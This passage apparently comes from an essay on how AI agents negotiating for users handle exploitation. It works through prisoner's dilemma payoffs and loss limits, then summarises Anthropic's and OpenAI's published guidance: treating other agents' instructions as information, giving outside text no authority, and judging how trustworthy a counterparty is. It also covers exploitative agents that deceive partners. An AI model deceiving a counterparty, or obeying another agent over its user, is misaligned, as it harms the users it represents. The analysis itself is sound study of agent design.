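Balancing an agent's own payoff against its partner's doesn't by itself make the agent reciprocate. Suppose an agent in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma values its partner's points half as much as its own. It cooperates with a defector, which exploits it, because cooperating is worth 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 to the agent and defecting only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. It defects against a cooperator, because defecting is worth 5 and cooperating only 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.

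A developer could instead subtract a penalty for exploitability:

score = payoff with a copy − λ × security shortfall

If the other partners are all constant defectors, choosing λ amounts to guessing their share *q*, because the score ranks strategies by average payoff when λ = *q*/(1 − *q*). With a 1% mistake rate and an expected 2% of defectors, always-cooperate scores highest among the strategies in the table. But every partner of such an agent could raise its payoff from about 3 to 5 by defecting, so the share of defectors would probably not stay at 2%.

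The alternative is to maximize welfare subject to a limit on losses. If the developer requires that no partner can gain by defecting, the agent can forgive up to about a third of defections and average 2.97 with a copy, only 0.02 less than always-cooperate. If the developer also caps the shortfall at 0.1, the agent forgives one defection in ten and averages 2.91. A cap of zero brings the average down to 2.25.

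A limit seems better here because it prevents a large welfare gain from offsetting an unlimited loss to exploiters. It should apply to the deviation gain as well as the shortfall, since exploiters become more common as they gain more. The developer still has to choose the numbers, and a limit that suits a monthly copper order may be far too loose for the sale of a company. The limit also holds only against exploiters the developer has found.

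### What developers ask of their agents

Published guidance from AI companies addresses some of these choices. Anthropic's constitution, for example, covers cases where Claude negotiates for one person with an agent that represents another. Claude should be honest and considerate towards people on the other side without representing their interests, and should treat the other agent's instructions as information, not commands. Claude should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, but can become suspicious of an agent once it is clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent.

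This resembles tit-for-tat because Claude starts out well disposed and changes its attitude in response to evidence. But many exploiters never make their intentions clear. Firm B's story about its production line, for example, would sound the same from an honest partner. The passage leaves open how soon Claude should trust an agent again after a breach, and Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on work with other agents later.

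In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to judge how trustworthy a counterparty is before using a tool to deal with it. Text from outside sources has no authority over the model by default. A model that delegates work has to make sure other agents keep to the limits its user agreed to. OpenAI lists deception among the high-risk activities that require explicit authorization, which seems to leave more room for an authorized bluff than Anthropic's request for honesty does.

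OpenAI also forbids its models from adopting goals beyond their instructions, including the goal of enforcing laws or morality. Read literally, this rule would let an agent retaliate against a supplier to protect its own user, but not punish a supplier for cheating someone else. That could be a problem in groups where cooperation depends on joint punishment, unless users authorize their agents to take part.

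Users will rarely spell out such details. An instruction to "get a good price for copper", for example, doesn't specify how much an agent should disclose or how many late deliveries it should forgive. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models working as agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

Both companies' rules put the people an agent serves first and restrict the means it may use on their behalf. This approach is closer to a limit than to a weighted sum, and neither company requires an agent to sacrifice its user's interests for a higher total. Firm A's agent could still propose the full swap of copper for aluminium, because A gains from it too.
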